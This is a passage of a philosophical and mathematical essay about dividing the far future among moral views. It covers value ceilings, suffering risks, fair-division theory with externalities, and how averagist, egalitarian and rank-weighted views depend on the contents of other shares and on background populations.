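On the separate method, even a view that treats goods and bads symmetrically is very sensitive to relatively small amounts of bads. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the ceiling, and that an equal amount of bads gets at least halfway to the floor. If the other roughly 10^22 accessible star systems all support flourishing life, the goods score almost 1, but one star system's worth of bads brings the total down to 0.5 or less.

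How much a view can lose also depends on how heavily bads weigh against goods. If a galaxy of nature counted as −10, the joint view in the table would reach its ceiling only if there were at most 2.4 such galaxies elsewhere, instead of 24. Bads might weigh heavily for moral reasons, or because suffering takes fewer resources to produce than happiness of the same intensity.

Forethought applies these distinctions to a future in which people use a small but meaningful fraction of resources to inflict harm as leverage. A mostly-great future is then likely only on views with a ceiling, joint aggregation and light bads. If people can prevent such harm, Forethought expects trade and compromise to fail only the linear views. That conclusion holds only if deliberate harm is the main source of bads. But the nature-lover fills its galaxies with wild nature because it loves wild nature, not to threaten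 anyone, and this can still leave a view with a ceiling on −24.

### The argument from 10^22 star systems

*Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Assadi (Forethought, January 2026), applies this to a future divided among many groups. It argues that if value has a ceiling, one group spending significant resources on what is good is enough to bring the future close to that ceiling only if the other groups produce no bads. If they do produce bads, and especially if badness has no limit, the value of the whole is probably negative. It could be anywhere from somewhat good to almost as bad as possible, depending on how much of the universe goes to bads.

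They illustrate the possible size of the loss with a calculation. If a common-sense utopia, which needs only one star system, is close to the ceiling, call its value 1. If the same resources can produce something equally bad, and badness grows in proportion to resources, then a universe that someone had optimised for badness would have a value of at least −10^22. With a probability p of that universe and the utopia otherwise, the expected value is

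(1 − p) − p × 10^22

which is negative if p is more than about one in 10^22. For MacAskill and Assadi this counts against views with a low ceiling. Such views have an odd implication, that humanity's survival would be bad in expectation, and so they are a poor basis for making survival the top priority. Suffering-focused writers do not take conclusions like this as a licence for violence. Vinding says that reducing suffering requires a firm commitment to non-violence, and the Center on Long-Term Risk advocates cooperation between people with different moral views.

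In a division, the bads might not be a remote possibility. Suppose one billionth of the star systems goes to a group whose practices are as bad as the utopia is good. That is still 10^13 systems, compared with a ceiling of 1.

Both calculations assume that badness has no lower limit. The evidence for this is a thought experiment. Suppose all the resources of the solar system will be used to support a huge number of beings in excruciating suffering. You could deploy a technology that will either make this future ten times larger or, with probability p, bring civilisation to a painless end before the suffering starts. MacAskill and Assadi find it at least fairly plausible that the larger future would be ten times as bad. In that case, the gamble is worth taking only if p is above 0.9. (They give the condition as p below 0.1, which would be right if p were the chance of the larger future.) They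 add that however bad such a future is, making it much bigger could always make it twice as bad.

This last step shows that badness has no limit, but not that it grows in proportion to scale. If badness grew with the square root of the number of star systems, making the hell four times as large would still double it, but the worst universe would be 10^11 times as bad as one infernal system instead of 10^22 times. If each tenfold increase in size added only as much badness as one infernal system, there would still be no limit, but the worst universe would be 23 times as bad as one system. Expected value would then turn negative only when the chance of that universe passed one in 24. A judgement about a hell ten times larger than the solar system can't settle which of these curves is right across 22 orders of magnitude.

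The motive for having a ceiling causes another difficulty. MacAskill and Assadi note that limits on value are one way to avoid *fanaticism*, where a tiny probability of something enormous dictates every decision. A view with a ceiling but no floor is still fanatical about bad outcomes, as the figure of one in 10^22 shows. Anyone who adopts a ceiling to avoid fanaticism therefore has the same reason to adopt a floor, but then faces the objection that vast amounts of extra suffering hardly count near the floor. They could instead give up both limits and accept a linear view, which would shrink the mismatch between goods and bads but make it less likely that one galaxy could satisfy the view.

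The idea that suffering never has diminishing returns is hard to state precisely. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that the idea probably shouldn't apply to small pains in otherwise happy lives, because then adding almost perfectly happy people to a happy world would make that world worse. It is more plausible for lives that are bad overall and for moments of torture. If that is right, a view might count a happy life with some pain in it as good, and apply the separate method only to the gravest suffering. It would then object to fewer things in other shares.

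A floor would do little for the view in a division anyway. In the last row of the table, the score stays at 0 until wild nature has shrunk to less than one galaxy. Forethought reaches the same result in general terms, finding that a future with plenty of goods and bads would reach both limits and have a net value of at most zero.

### Would the bads be rare?

Losses this large require somebody to produce the bads, and one reply is that few people would want to. MacAskill and Assadi themselves expect that some future people will try to maximise the good and that a much smaller number, though not zero, will try to maximise the bad. They consider this expectation reasonable but have no data for it.

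Even if cruelty is rare, other sources of suffering may not be. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (an s-risk is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale) distinguishes between suffering that people cause on purpose, suffering that is a side effect of pursuing other goals, and suffering from natural processes that nobody directs.

Factory farming is the clearest evidence on side effects. According to Forethought, it didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals. Farmers did not intend to make animals suffer, and the industry grew while people became richer and better educated. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering it causes may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the same centuries. Chickens cannot protest or organise as many oppressed groups have, and Forethought notes that people might design digital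 minds that never complain.

A more hopeful version of the reply is that side effects are cheap to avoid and will become cheaper. A civilisation with thousands of galaxies could surely afford to feed itself without cages. Forethought applies the same reasoning to digital beings. If improving their lives costs little, a minority who cares about them could pay the majority to do it. But a low cost hasn't always been enough. Woolley's median shopper would cover only about a tenth of the extra cost of cage-free eggs. Wealth hasn't reliably made people more generous either. According to Forethought's figures, the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion, about 6% of that. The votes for cage bans are more encouraging.

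Nobody knows how these tendencies would develop in societies with advanced technology. Minds that people design from scratch may not need pain, and food may no longer require animals. Vinding cites arguments by the political scientist Daniel Deudney and the writer Phil Torres that settling space would lead to continual war, which would be another source of suffering. MacAskill and Assadi think it plausible that a star system is much easier to defend than to attack. If so, such wars might be less common than Deudney and Torres fear.

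Wild nature is a harder case than cages. Farmers who keep hens in cages want cheap eggs, and would presumably be happy to get them some other way. The nature-lover wants the wild nature itself, with its predators, parasites and hunger. Removing the suffering would change the thing it values, and if the galaxies were left empty it would lose all 25 of its points. The bad is then common and can't be avoided without a large loss, because it is what another view mainly does with its share.

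## What becomes of fair division when recipients care about each other's portions?

Each of the four views in the hundred-galaxy example received 25 galaxies, but the suffering-minimiser still ended up 25 points below an empty universe. Whether that outcome is unfair depends on what fairness requires. Mathematicians have studied fair division since the 1940s, when Hugo Steinhaus formulated the problem of dividing a cake among people who like different parts of it. The cake stands for anything divisible that varies from place to place, such as land.

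### Two tests of a fair split

A division among *n* people is *proportional* if each person gets at least 1/n of the cake's value, by their own valuation. It is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's piece. When the whole cake is handed out, an envy-free division is proportional, because a person who thinks no piece is better than their own must value their own at 1/n or more. With three or more people, a proportional division may not be envy-free, because someone who values their own piece at a third of the cake may value a neighbour's at half.

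For two selfish people, cut-and-choose gives each at least half the cake's value by their own reckoning, and neither prefers the other's piece. One person cuts the cake into two pieces she values equally, and the other takes the piece he prefers. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. She likes both equally, so she cuts between the flavours, without needing to know his tastes. He gets three quarters of his enjoyment from chocolate and takes that piece. She has half the value by her reckoning and he has three quarters by his, so neither wants to swap.

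### When people value each other's pieces

Brânzei, Procaccia and Zhang (2013), in *Externalities in Cake Cutting*, let the value of a piece depend on who receives it. Write V_ij(X) for what person *i* gains when piece X goes to person *j*. The value of a whole division to *i* is the sum of these terms over all the recipients, so this is an additive outside concern, with the restriction that no term can be negative. People can welcome what others receive or be indifferent to it, but they can't object. The definitions then become:

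- *Proportional*: each person gets at least 1/n of the value of the division they would like best, which may be one that gives them no cake.
- *Swap envy-free*: nobody would gain by exchanging pieces with someone else, counting what they feel about the other person having their old piece.
- *Swap stable*: nobody would gain if any two people exchanged pieces, even two other people.

Swap envy-freeness no longer guarantees a proportional division. Suppose Dana has the middle third of a cake and cares only that Eli gets the eastern third and Farah the western one. If Eli gets the western third and Farah the eastern one, Dana's value is 0, and swapping her own piece with either of theirs wouldn't raise it. Swap stability rules out this division, because Dana would gain if Eli and Farah swapped.

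The main theorems are that a swap-stable division of the whole cake is always proportional, and that one always exists if the values vary continuously along the cake. The proof of the first adds up the "no swap helps" conditions for every pair of people. The total says that person *i* gets at least

(1/n) × [V_i1(C) + V_i2(C) + … + V_in(C)]

where C is the whole cake. This is the average of what *i* would get if one person, picked at random, received everything. Since no term is negative, the sum in brackets is at least as large as the value of *i*'s favourite division, so *i* gets at least 1/n of that.

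To prove the existence theorem, Brânzei and colleagues use a result by the mathematician Noga Alon to cut the cake into *n* bundles, one per person. Each person is indifferent to which bundle any given recipient gets, so swapping bundles makes no difference to anyone. The division may take up to (n − 1)n² cuts, or 48 for four people.

Finding a fair division is harder than proving that one exists. Standard procedures involve asking people what a stretch of cake is worth, or where to cut to get a given value. Brânzei and colleagues show that if each question concerns one recipient at a time, no finite procedure is certain to find a proportional division, even for two people. Procedures using such questions can still guarantee each of n people 1/n² of the value of their best outcome, which is a sixteenth for four people. If people can instead describe their favourite way of handing out a whole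 stretch, every classical proportional procedure works again.

### Testing the hundred galaxies

By the classical definitions, the example is perfectly fair. All the galaxies are alike, everyone has 25, and each view's own share is worth a quarter of what all 100 would be worth to it. (For the suffering-minimiser, that is a quarter of nothing.)

When views care about each other's portions, whether a division is fair depends on the benchmark. Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues compare several in *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021), and three are easy to apply here. The first is a quarter of the value of the view's best outcome, which corresponds to the rule in *Fair Public Decision Making* (2016) that each player should get 1/n of what they would get as dictator. The second is the average over recipients, the quantity in the proof above. The third, which they propose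 themselves, is the *general fair share*, the value of the view's worst outcome plus a quarter of the difference between its worst and best.

| View | Score in the division | Quarter of its best | Average over recipients | General fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Nature-lover | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Suffering-minimiser | −25 | 0 | −25 | −75 |
| Traditionalist | 15 | 25 | 15 | −5 |

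The suffering-minimiser and the traditionalist fall short of a quarter of their best. No division could give everyone that much, because the nature-lover needs at least 25 galaxies of wild nature to reach its benchmark and the suffering-minimiser needs there to be none. Brânzei and colleagues warn that negative concerns invalidate some of their positive results, and here their proof breaks down at its last step. The suffering-minimiser's values add up to −100 across the four possible recipients, well below its best outcome of 0, so a swap-stable division guarantees it only the average, −25. That is also its expected score in a fair lottery for everything.

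A quarter of the best possible score is a fragile benchmark in any case. If we add 1 to the suffering-minimiser's value for every galaxy, whoever receives it, its preferences between divisions of all 100 galaxies stay the same, but it now scores 75 out of a possible 100 and easily clears the benchmark of 25. *The Complexity of Fair Division of Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2023) uses this kind of shift to assume that all values are non-negative. The shift doesn't affect tests based on swaps, which only compare one division with another. It also doesn't affect whether a division meets the average or the general fair share, because those benchmarks rise by the same amount as the score.

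The general fair share is easy to satisfy but weak. Under it, the nature-lover could take 75 galaxies before the suffering-minimiser had grounds to complain. The average over recipients is stricter, but a division can meet it exactly and still leave a view far worse off than if nobody had settled anything.

The equal split passes both swap tests, since exchanging 25 galaxies for 25 identical ones changes nothing. It is also the only way of handing out all 100 galaxies that is swap envy-free. The hedonist, the nature-lover and the traditionalist each want at least as many galaxies as anyone else, so those three must have equal shares. The suffering-minimiser wants at least as many as the nature-lover, because otherwise it would gain by swapping shares and leaving the larger one empty, so all four must get 25.

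This is an odd sort of fairness, because the suffering-minimiser's galaxies are empty. If they went to the traditionalist, its score would rise from 15 to 40 and no other score would change. But the hedonist and the nature-lover would then envy the traditionalist, and the suffering-minimiser, left with no galaxies, would want to swap with the nature-lover. So the swap test rules out a change that would help one view without hurting the others.

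It also misses the suffering-minimiser's complaint. The test checks whether a view would like somebody else to hold a galaxy, but the suffering-minimiser objects to what the nature-lover does with any galaxy it holds. Velez (2016), in *Fairness and externalities*, defends the swap test for people who care about others, and proves that divisions passing it exist for many such people, including those who dislike inequality. His setting is the division of indivisible goods and money, where the only question is who gets what, whereas moral views also disagree about what should happen after the division.

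### Galaxies that nobody can cut

A cake can be cut anywhere, but a view might want a particular galaxy whole. If two people both want one indivisible thing, somebody will envy whoever gets it. The usual remedy is to require only *envy-freeness up to one item*, meaning that any envy between two people would disappear if one suitable item were set aside. Such a division always exists when recipients care only about their own portions.

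Aziz and colleagues extended envy-freeness up to one item to outside concerns, positive and negative, using the swap test. They proved that such a division always exists for two parties. For three, they proved it where every value is 0 or 1 and nobody prefers an item to go to someone else, by reducing the problem to a limited number of small cases and checking them by computer. In *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities*, Connor, Narayan and colleagues (2026) showed that such a division does not always exist for *n* parties. The best possible guarantee is envy-freeness up to a number of items that grows like √n, even if every outside concern is about the same single party.

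The failure matters little when there are only a few views. The formula in the proof rules out the one-item guarantee only when there are more than about 18,000 parties, though Connor and colleagues leave open how small a counterexample could be. The positive half of the result is more useful, because a view with millions of galaxies would hardly notice if a few dropped out of the comparison. But a guarantee "up to one item" doesn't help when the item is the Temple Mount, since setting it aside removes the whole dispute from the test.

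Other notions of fairness hold up less well. A party's *maximin share* is the most it could guarantee itself by dividing the items into *n* bundles and receiving the worst one. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items With Externalities* (2018) extends this to parties who benefit from what others receive, and shows that a division can still give everyone approximately their share. But Mishra, Padala and Gujar (2021), in *Fair Allocation with Special Externalities*, also allow parties to be harmed by what others receive, and prove that there may be no fraction of the maximin share that a division can always guarantee.

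All these methods depend on what the parties say they value, and a view could exaggerate its objections. To remove the incentive, Connor and colleagues prepare bundles that every party regards as nearly equal, whoever receives them, and then assign the bundles at random. Each party's expected score is then its average over recipients whatever it reports, so it gains nothing by lying. But this gives a weaker guarantee, with up to the order of *n* items set aside instead of √n. A strong objection, sincere or not, also has no effect on the objector's expected outcome.

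### What market prices leave out

Suppose the views instead bought and sold galaxies at market prices. Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, asked when people who care about others trade exactly as selfish people would. The condition is that a person's ranking of the things they might own never depends on what others own or could buy. Such a person's utility has the form

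U_i = V_i(m_i(x_i), everything about the others)

where x_i is what person *i* consumes, m_i is an *internal utility* that depends on nothing else, and V_i rises with m_i. What *i* buys then depends only on prices and *i*'s own income. The converse also holds, given some technical assumptions.

Dufwenberg and colleagues call this condition separability, but it is weaker than separability as defined earlier. If everything I own is worth twice as much to me when my neighbours are happy, my value is interdependent, but my ranking of things to buy stays the same. Additive outside concerns always meet the condition, while the wish for at least one wild galaxy somewhere does not.

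If everyone meets the condition and always wants more for themselves, the market settles on the same prices and purchases as if everyone were selfish. Even strong objections may therefore leave no trace in prices or sales. If the traditionalist disliked copied minds a thousand times more, it would still bid the same amount for every galaxy, as long as it took the hedonist's holdings as given. The egg buyers' concern about other people's eggs was likewise hidden until they voted.

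Economists usually defend markets with two theorems. Under the First Welfare Theorem, a competitive market reaches an *efficient* outcome, one where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Under the Second, any efficient outcome can be reached by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. When people care about each other, the First generally fails, but the Second still holds if any extra resources could be shared so that everyone is better off, a condition Dufwenberg and colleagues call social monotonicity.

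The "hateful society" example shows how badly things can go without social monotonicity. Two people each have a total utility equal to their own internal utility minus twice the other's. If both have an internal utility of 10, both totals are −10, and if they destroyed everything they owned, both would rise to 0. But each always wants more for themselves, so they go on consuming. The empty outcome is efficient, but no redistribution of wealth leads a market to it. Extra goods can't help both people either, because each person's internal gain would have to be more than double the other's. The hundred galaxies example also fails social monotonicity, since no additional galaxy could make the suffering-minimiser better off.

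The First Theorem can fail even when people are kind to each other. In another of their examples, two people own one unit of a good each and a third owns nothing. Each owner values a unit in the other owner's hands at 1 and a unit in the poor person's hands at 2/3, and gets nothing from keeping their own. At the start, each owner scores 1. Neither gives to the poor person, because that would add only 2/3 to their score, while giving to the other owner would add 1. If both gave to the poor person, who would then have two units, each owner would score 4/3, but they need a binding agreement to do this.

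How much of this applies to a division of the future depends on how many buyers there are. The result that people trade as if selfish assumes that each buyer is too small to affect prices or what others end up with. That is nearly true of someone buying a box of eggs, but not of a view with a quarter of all the galaxies. If the suffering-minimiser bought a galaxy that the nature-lover wanted, there would be one fewer galaxy of wild nature. The suffering-minimiser would therefore have a reason to bid, and the price would reflect part of its objection. Prices reflect objections least when a view has many adherents who each buy alone.

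The result also depends on there being little uncertainty and no public goods. Heidhues and Riedel (2007), in *Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?*, found that people who care about others typically stop behaving as if they were selfish when outcomes are uncertain, and that their concerns affect both demand and outcomes when there are public goods. Buyers of distant galaxies would face a lot of uncertainty, including whether aliens had got there first, so some of their concerns for one another would probably affect what they bought.

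## Why do averagist and egalitarian views depend on what other shares contain?

Most of the results on fair division assume that a view can value each share on its own and then add up the values. Average utilitarianism doesn't work that way. It ranks futures by the average *welfare* of everyone in them, where welfare means how well a person's whole life goes for that person, and 0 marks a life that is neither good nor bad to live. If N people have a total welfare of T, the value of the future is

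V = T / N

Suppose that averagists, the people who hold this view, fill their share with 25 people at welfare 10. The average then depends on who else exists, and so does the effect of adding one more person to their share:

| Who lives in the other shares | Average welfare | Average after the averagists add a person at welfare 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 9.73 |
| 75 people at welfare 2 | 4 | 3.99 |
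| 2,500 people at welfare 2 | 2.0792 | 2.0796 |

The average drops from 10 to 4 when 75 people live elsewhere, and to about 2.08 when 2,500 do, even though nobody has interfered with the averagists' share and everyone in the table has a good life. Unlike the suffering-minimiser, who lost value because other galaxies contained suffering, the averagists lose value because other galaxies contain good lives that are less good than the ones in their own share.

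The last column shows why this value depends on the other shares. Adding a person at welfare 3 lowers an average of 4 but raises an average of 2.0792, so the averagists can't decide whether to create this person without knowing what the other shares contain. If the 75 others had a welfare of 20, the averagists would do best to leave their own share empty, because the average would be 20 without their 25 people and 17.5 with them.

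Averagists who had the future to themselves would need only a single planet, because one person at welfare 10 gives the same average as a billion. If other shares contain people at welfare 2, averagists would need seven people at welfare 10 for each of them to bring the average back up to 9. That is 525 in the second row and 17,500 in the third.

The scale from extinction to the best feasible future doesn't quite work for measuring this loss, because a world without people has no average wellbeing. Averagists who count past lives can still use the scale, since even after extinction there would be an average for everyone who had ever lived.

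### What averagists want from the other shares

Averagists want other views to create fewer people below the average, and this can lead them to prefer that those views create bad lives rather than good ones. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, start from ten people at welfare 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5, so average utilitarianism prefers adding the one bad life. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. In the example above, averagists would prefer the other shares to contain ten people at −1, which leaves an average of 6.9, rather than 75 people at 2.

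Averagists' preference for smaller numbers doesn't give them a reason to end lives. In *The Sum of Averages*, Grill (2023) lists a common objection to averagism, that it implies it would be better if people with below-average lives died at once. That follows if the average covers only the people alive at a given time. Here the average covers everyone who ever lives, so someone who dies early stays in it with a worse life.

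Averagists would also like people in other shares to live better. Raising the 75 people there by one unit each lifts the average by 0.75, whereas raising the 25 in the averagists' own share by one unit each lifts it by only 0.25. Total utilitarians would agree, but they disagree with averagists about adding people. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people at welfare 1, and a choice between raising them all to 2 and creating new people at 1.5. Total utilitarians will create the new people if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. Averagists will always raise the existing people, because new people at 1.5 can never bring the average up to 2.

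### Views that count both numbers and averages

Some philosophers want larger populations to count for something, but less and less as they grow. *Variable-value* views, which Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983 and Yew-Kwang Ng also discussed, multiply the average by a function of population size:

V = (T / N) × g(N)

Here g rises with N but flattens out and never passes some limit. A more general version also applies a rising function to the average. For small populations, g can be nearly a straight line, and the view then behaves like total utilitarianism. Once g is flat, the view behaves like average utilitarianism.

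A variable-value view multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that levels off as the population grows. Whether other people's good lives raise or lower the result depends on how early the function levels off. Take g(N) = N / (N + k), which reaches half its limit when there are k people, and suppose the averagists' share holds 25 people at welfare 10. If k is 25, the value is 5 when nobody else exists and 3.2 when 75 people at welfare 2 live elsewhere. If k is 1,000, the same 75 people raise the value from 0.24 to 0.36. So on a variable-value view, the first people in other shares may add value while later people with equally good lives reduce it.

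### Counting inequality as bad

Egalitarian views often start with total or average welfare and subtract a penalty for inequality, I:

- total version: V = T − I × N
- average version: V = T / N − I

One measure of inequality is the average gap in welfare between two people picked at random. With 25 people at 10 and 75 at 2, a random pair comes from different groups 37.5% of the time, and the gap between the groups is 8, so the average gap is 3. If a view gives this gap a weight of α, then I = 3α, and on the average version the future is worth 4 − 3α.

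This penalty can give egalitarians a reason to lower the welfare of the best-off, which averagists never have. If the 25 people drop from 10 to 9, the average falls by 0.25 and the average gap falls by 0.375, so egalitarians see the change as an improvement if α is greater than 2/3. With 2,500 people at welfare 2, α only needs to be greater than about 0.505. Egalitarians with an α of 0.6 would oppose the change in the first case and favour it in the second, even though the 25 people are affected in the same way. It also doesn't matter whose share the 25 live in, so egalitarians whose own people had a welfare of 2 would have just as much reason to want a richer share to become poorer.

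Tarsney and Thomas keep α below 1/2, which guarantees that raising somebody's welfare never makes things worse overall. On such a view, lowering the welfare of the best-off is still good in one respect, but never good enough to be worth doing.

### Weighting people by rank

*Rank-discounted utilitarianism* expresses a concern for the worse-off without any penalty for inequality. It lines people up from the worst-off to the best-off and gives each a weight according to their place in the line:

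V = f(1) × w₁ + f(2) × w₂ + f(3) × w₃ + …

where w₁ is the welfare of the worst-off person, w₂ that of the next, and so on. Every weight is positive, and no weight is larger than the one before it. The economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber proposed a version for populations of any size in which f(k) = β^k, with β between 0 and 1, so the weights shrink towards zero.

Because every weight is positive, this view gives no reason to lower anyone's welfare, even that of the richest. But it gives a much stronger reason than averagism to help the worst-off, wherever they live. Suppose β is 0.9. The 25 people at welfare 10 are worth 83.5 if nobody else exists. Adding the 75 people at welfare 2 drops the total to 18.0, because the 25 now rank 76th to 100th, where the weights are tiny. Raising all 75 from 2 to 3 would add 9.0, while raising the 25 from 10 to 1,000 would add only 3.1. Someone who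 holds this view would want to spend almost everything on other shares.

There is still a reason to limit the number of people. Adding one person at welfare 2 lowers the value from 83.5 to 77.0, because that person takes first place in the line and pushes the 25 others back by one.

### When the rest of the world is very large

In practice, these views may differ little from additive ones. Tarsney and Thomas prove that if a choice leaves enough people unaffected (the *background population*), many non-additive views rank the options almost exactly as some additive view does.

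The proof for average utilitarianism takes a few lines. Let M be the number of people in the background and c their average welfare. If a view adds n people with a total welfare of T, the new average is (T + cM) / (n + M). Subtracting c gives the difference that the new people make:

(T − cn) / (n + M)

The numerator is the value of the new people according to *critical-level utilitarianism*, which values each life at its welfare minus a fixed critical level, here c, so lives below that level count as losses. The denominator differs between options only because n does. As M grows, the denominators become nearly equal, and the option with the larger numerator ranks higher.

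The proof also shows how large M has to be. Suppose critical-level utilitarianism prefers option B to option A. If the two options add n_B and n_A people and have critical-level values of v_B and v_A, averagists will agree with it when

M > (n_B × v_A − n_A × v_B) / (v_B − v_A)

Suppose the people in other shares have an average welfare of 2, and averagists can create either 25 people at welfare 10 (option A) or 500 people at welfare 3 (option B). With a critical level of 2, A has a value of 25 × 8 = 200 and B has a value of 500 × 1 = 500. But A gives the higher overall average if the other shares contain fewer than 292 people, and B does if they contain 292 or more. With 75 people elsewhere, averagists choose A, for an average of 4 instead of 2.87. With 2,500 people elsewhere, they choose B, for an average of 2.17 instead of 2.08.

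Variable-value views approach the same critical-level theory as the population grows, because g becomes almost flat. No population size is large enough to guarantee this for every such view, because g may stay close to a straight line up to any size.

Egalitarian views of the kind above approach *prioritarianism*, which adds up people's welfare after applying a function that gives more weight to gains for the worse-off. The reason is similar. A few extra people hardly change the overall distribution, so each of them has a small effect that doesn't depend on the others, and the effects add up. For the total version with the average gap as its penalty, a new person at welfare w counts for

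w − 2α × (average distance between w and people in the background) + α × (average gap within the background)

Suppose everyone in the background is at welfare 2 and α is 0.4. A person at 10 then counts for 10 − 0.8 × 8 = 3.6, and two people at 2 count for 4. Egalitarians with a small share would therefore rather create two people at welfare 2 than one at welfare 10. If their share were the whole world, they would choose the one person at 10, because that person would count for 10 and the pair would still count for 4.

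If a rank-weighted view's weights level off at some positive number, the view approaches total utilitarianism, provided that none of the new lives is worse than the worst in the background. Asheim and Zuber's weights shrink to zero, and their view doesn't approach any reasonable additive view. It comes to give absolute priority to the worse-off, with a critical level equal to the welfare of the best-off person in the background. If β is 0.9 and at least 66 people live elsewhere at welfare 100, adding someone at 99.9 makes the world worse. In some cases, adding one such life is so bad that no number of even better lives could make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and write, "This seems crazy to us."

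### What a small share inherits

A view with a small share can treat the other shares as background, as long as it can't change them. If thousands of views divided the future, the background would be thousands of times larger than any one share. With an even split among four, it would be only about three times as large, which is too small in the example above.

If the theorem applies, averagists are no longer easily satisfied. Each extra galaxy of people above the critical level counts for about as much to averagists as the last, so they want as many galaxies as total utilitarians do and compete with them.

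The contents of the other shares also determine the averagists' critical level. If 2,500 people elsewhere had lives at −1, which are worse than not living at all, averagists would rather fill their share with 1,000 people at −0.5 than with 25 people at 10. The overall average would be −0.86 in the first case and −0.89 in the second.

Others could exploit this dependence. In the 2020 version of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas imagine averagists in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy who can exchange only messages. The Andromedans breed quintillions of tiny, short-lived animals with bland experiences and send proof. This moves the averagists' critical level close to zero, so they start running the Milky Way much as total utilitarians would. The averagists can't do the same to the total utilitarians, because total utilitarianism is separable.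 The trick would also work less well if the universe already contained so many other beings that the new animals hardly changed the average, and it would take more resources to use on egalitarians, who respond to the whole spread of welfare.

### Why agreement doesn't bring back the loss

The theorem only determines which option is better, and even the better option can be poor by averagist standards. With 2,500 people at welfare 2 elsewhere, the averagists' better option gives an average of 2.17, compared with 10 if their share were the only one. Their ranking matches the critical-level ranking only because their share now has almost no effect on the average. Their 25 people at welfare 10 raise the average by 0.08 when 2,500 others exist and by 0.00008 when 2.5 million do. A critical-level utilitarian would value the same 25 people at 200 in both cases.

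Tarsney and Thomas also prove that the two theories come to agree about the ratios between gains, for example that option B's gain is 2.5 times option A's. This partly reassures averagists who care only about how their options compare. But these ratios compare only changes within one share, so averagists can't use them to decide whether they should have agreed to the division.

Tarsney and Thomas define the background as the smallest number of people at each level of welfare who will exist whichever option is chosen. The other shares aren't background to the decision about how to divide the future, because that decision determines their populations. Only beings outside the division could be background, such as the mammals that have died since the extinction of the dinosaurs. A conservative estimate puts their number at 6.6 × 10^17, which is far more than the 10^10 humans now alive but far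 fewer than the 10^52 lives that, on one estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a civilisation of digital minds spread through space could contain.

A background population larger than that would have to include alien civilisations. The universe seems to be at least 100 times larger than the part humanity could reach, so if civilisations are common, at least 99% of them are out of reach. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this possibility than in their figure for mammals.

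For averagists, the relative value of two improvements can depend heavily on the size of the background population. The 2020 version compares adding 10^17 future people at welfare 2 with raising 10^10 living people from 1 to 1.5. For averagists, the first improvement is about twice as large as the second if nobody else exists, about 4,000 times as large with a background of 10^13 beings at welfare 0, and about 40 million times as large with 10^20, which matches the critical-level figure.

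If the background were much larger than all the shares together, averagism would be close to additive across the whole division, and each share would contribute T − cn. If c, the background's average welfare, is 0, the 2,500 people at welfare 2 contribute 5,000, compared with 250 from the averagists' own share. If c is 3, they contribute −2,500. Tarsney and Thomas think c is probably close to zero, and perhaps slightly negative, if most background beings are small animals that die young. If most belong to advanced alien civilisations, c could be almost anything. So whether averagists should count their neighbours' good lives as a gain may depend on how well off aliens are.

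### Should ancient Egypt matter?

Many philosophers think this kind of dependence refutes averagism. Jeff McMahan made the objection in 1981, and Derek Parfit gave it its standard form in 1984. Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child who would have a good life. According to averagism, the answer depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because if they lived very well, the child might lower the average. But the Egyptians' welfare seems irrelevant to the couple's choice.

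The large-background theorem doesn't answer this objection, because it implies that averagists will compare the child's welfare with a critical level that the Egyptians' welfare helps to set. Forethought raises the same objection to views that put an upper limit on the value of the whole universe.

One reply is to leave out everyone the decision-maker can no longer affect, so that averagists would average only the welfare of people in their own causal future. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the simple idea of making the world better and sets people with identical values against each other. In their example, Ann chooses first, between one person at welfare 0 who will have died before Ben chooses and one person at −1 who will live later. Ben then chooses between three people at 5 and one person at 6.

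- If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that life as past and creates the one person at 6. From Ann's position the average is 3.
- If Ann creates the person at −1, Ben counts that life, and the three people at 5 now give him the better average. From Ann's position the average is 3.5.

Ann therefore creates the miserable person. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 from Ann's position and 5 from Ben's. A binding agreement could prevent this outcome, but without one, two averagists with full information and the same theory produce a result that both think is worse.

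Grill proposes taking the average within each generation and adding up the averages. Ancient Egyptians would then have no bearing on a child born today. In a division, the obvious counterpart is to take the average within each share and add up the shares, which would make the view separable between them. But Tarsney and colleagues show that sums of averages have a serious flaw. Their example uses two birth periods, and the table replaces the periods with two shares:

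| | First share | Second share | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Jo at 21, Kim at 31 (average 26) | Ida at 11 (average 11) | 37 |
| After Jo moves | Kim at 30 (average 30) | Ida at 10, Jo at 20 (average 15) | 45 |

All three people are worse off, yet both averages have gone up, because Jo was below the average of the first share and above that of the second. A view of this kind would favour moving people between shares even when the move harmed everyone. The view avoids this problem only if such moves are impossible.

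Tarsney and colleagues also doubt that generations are the right groups. If they were, an ancient Mesoamerican woman deciding whether to have a child would have had to consider the Egyptians of her day, even though neither people could cross the ocean between them. Parents today might have reason to avoid a year when cicadas hatch in huge numbers. It also isn't clear who belongs to the same generation in distant galaxies, because according to special relativity the time order of events that are far enough apart depends on how fast the observer is moving.

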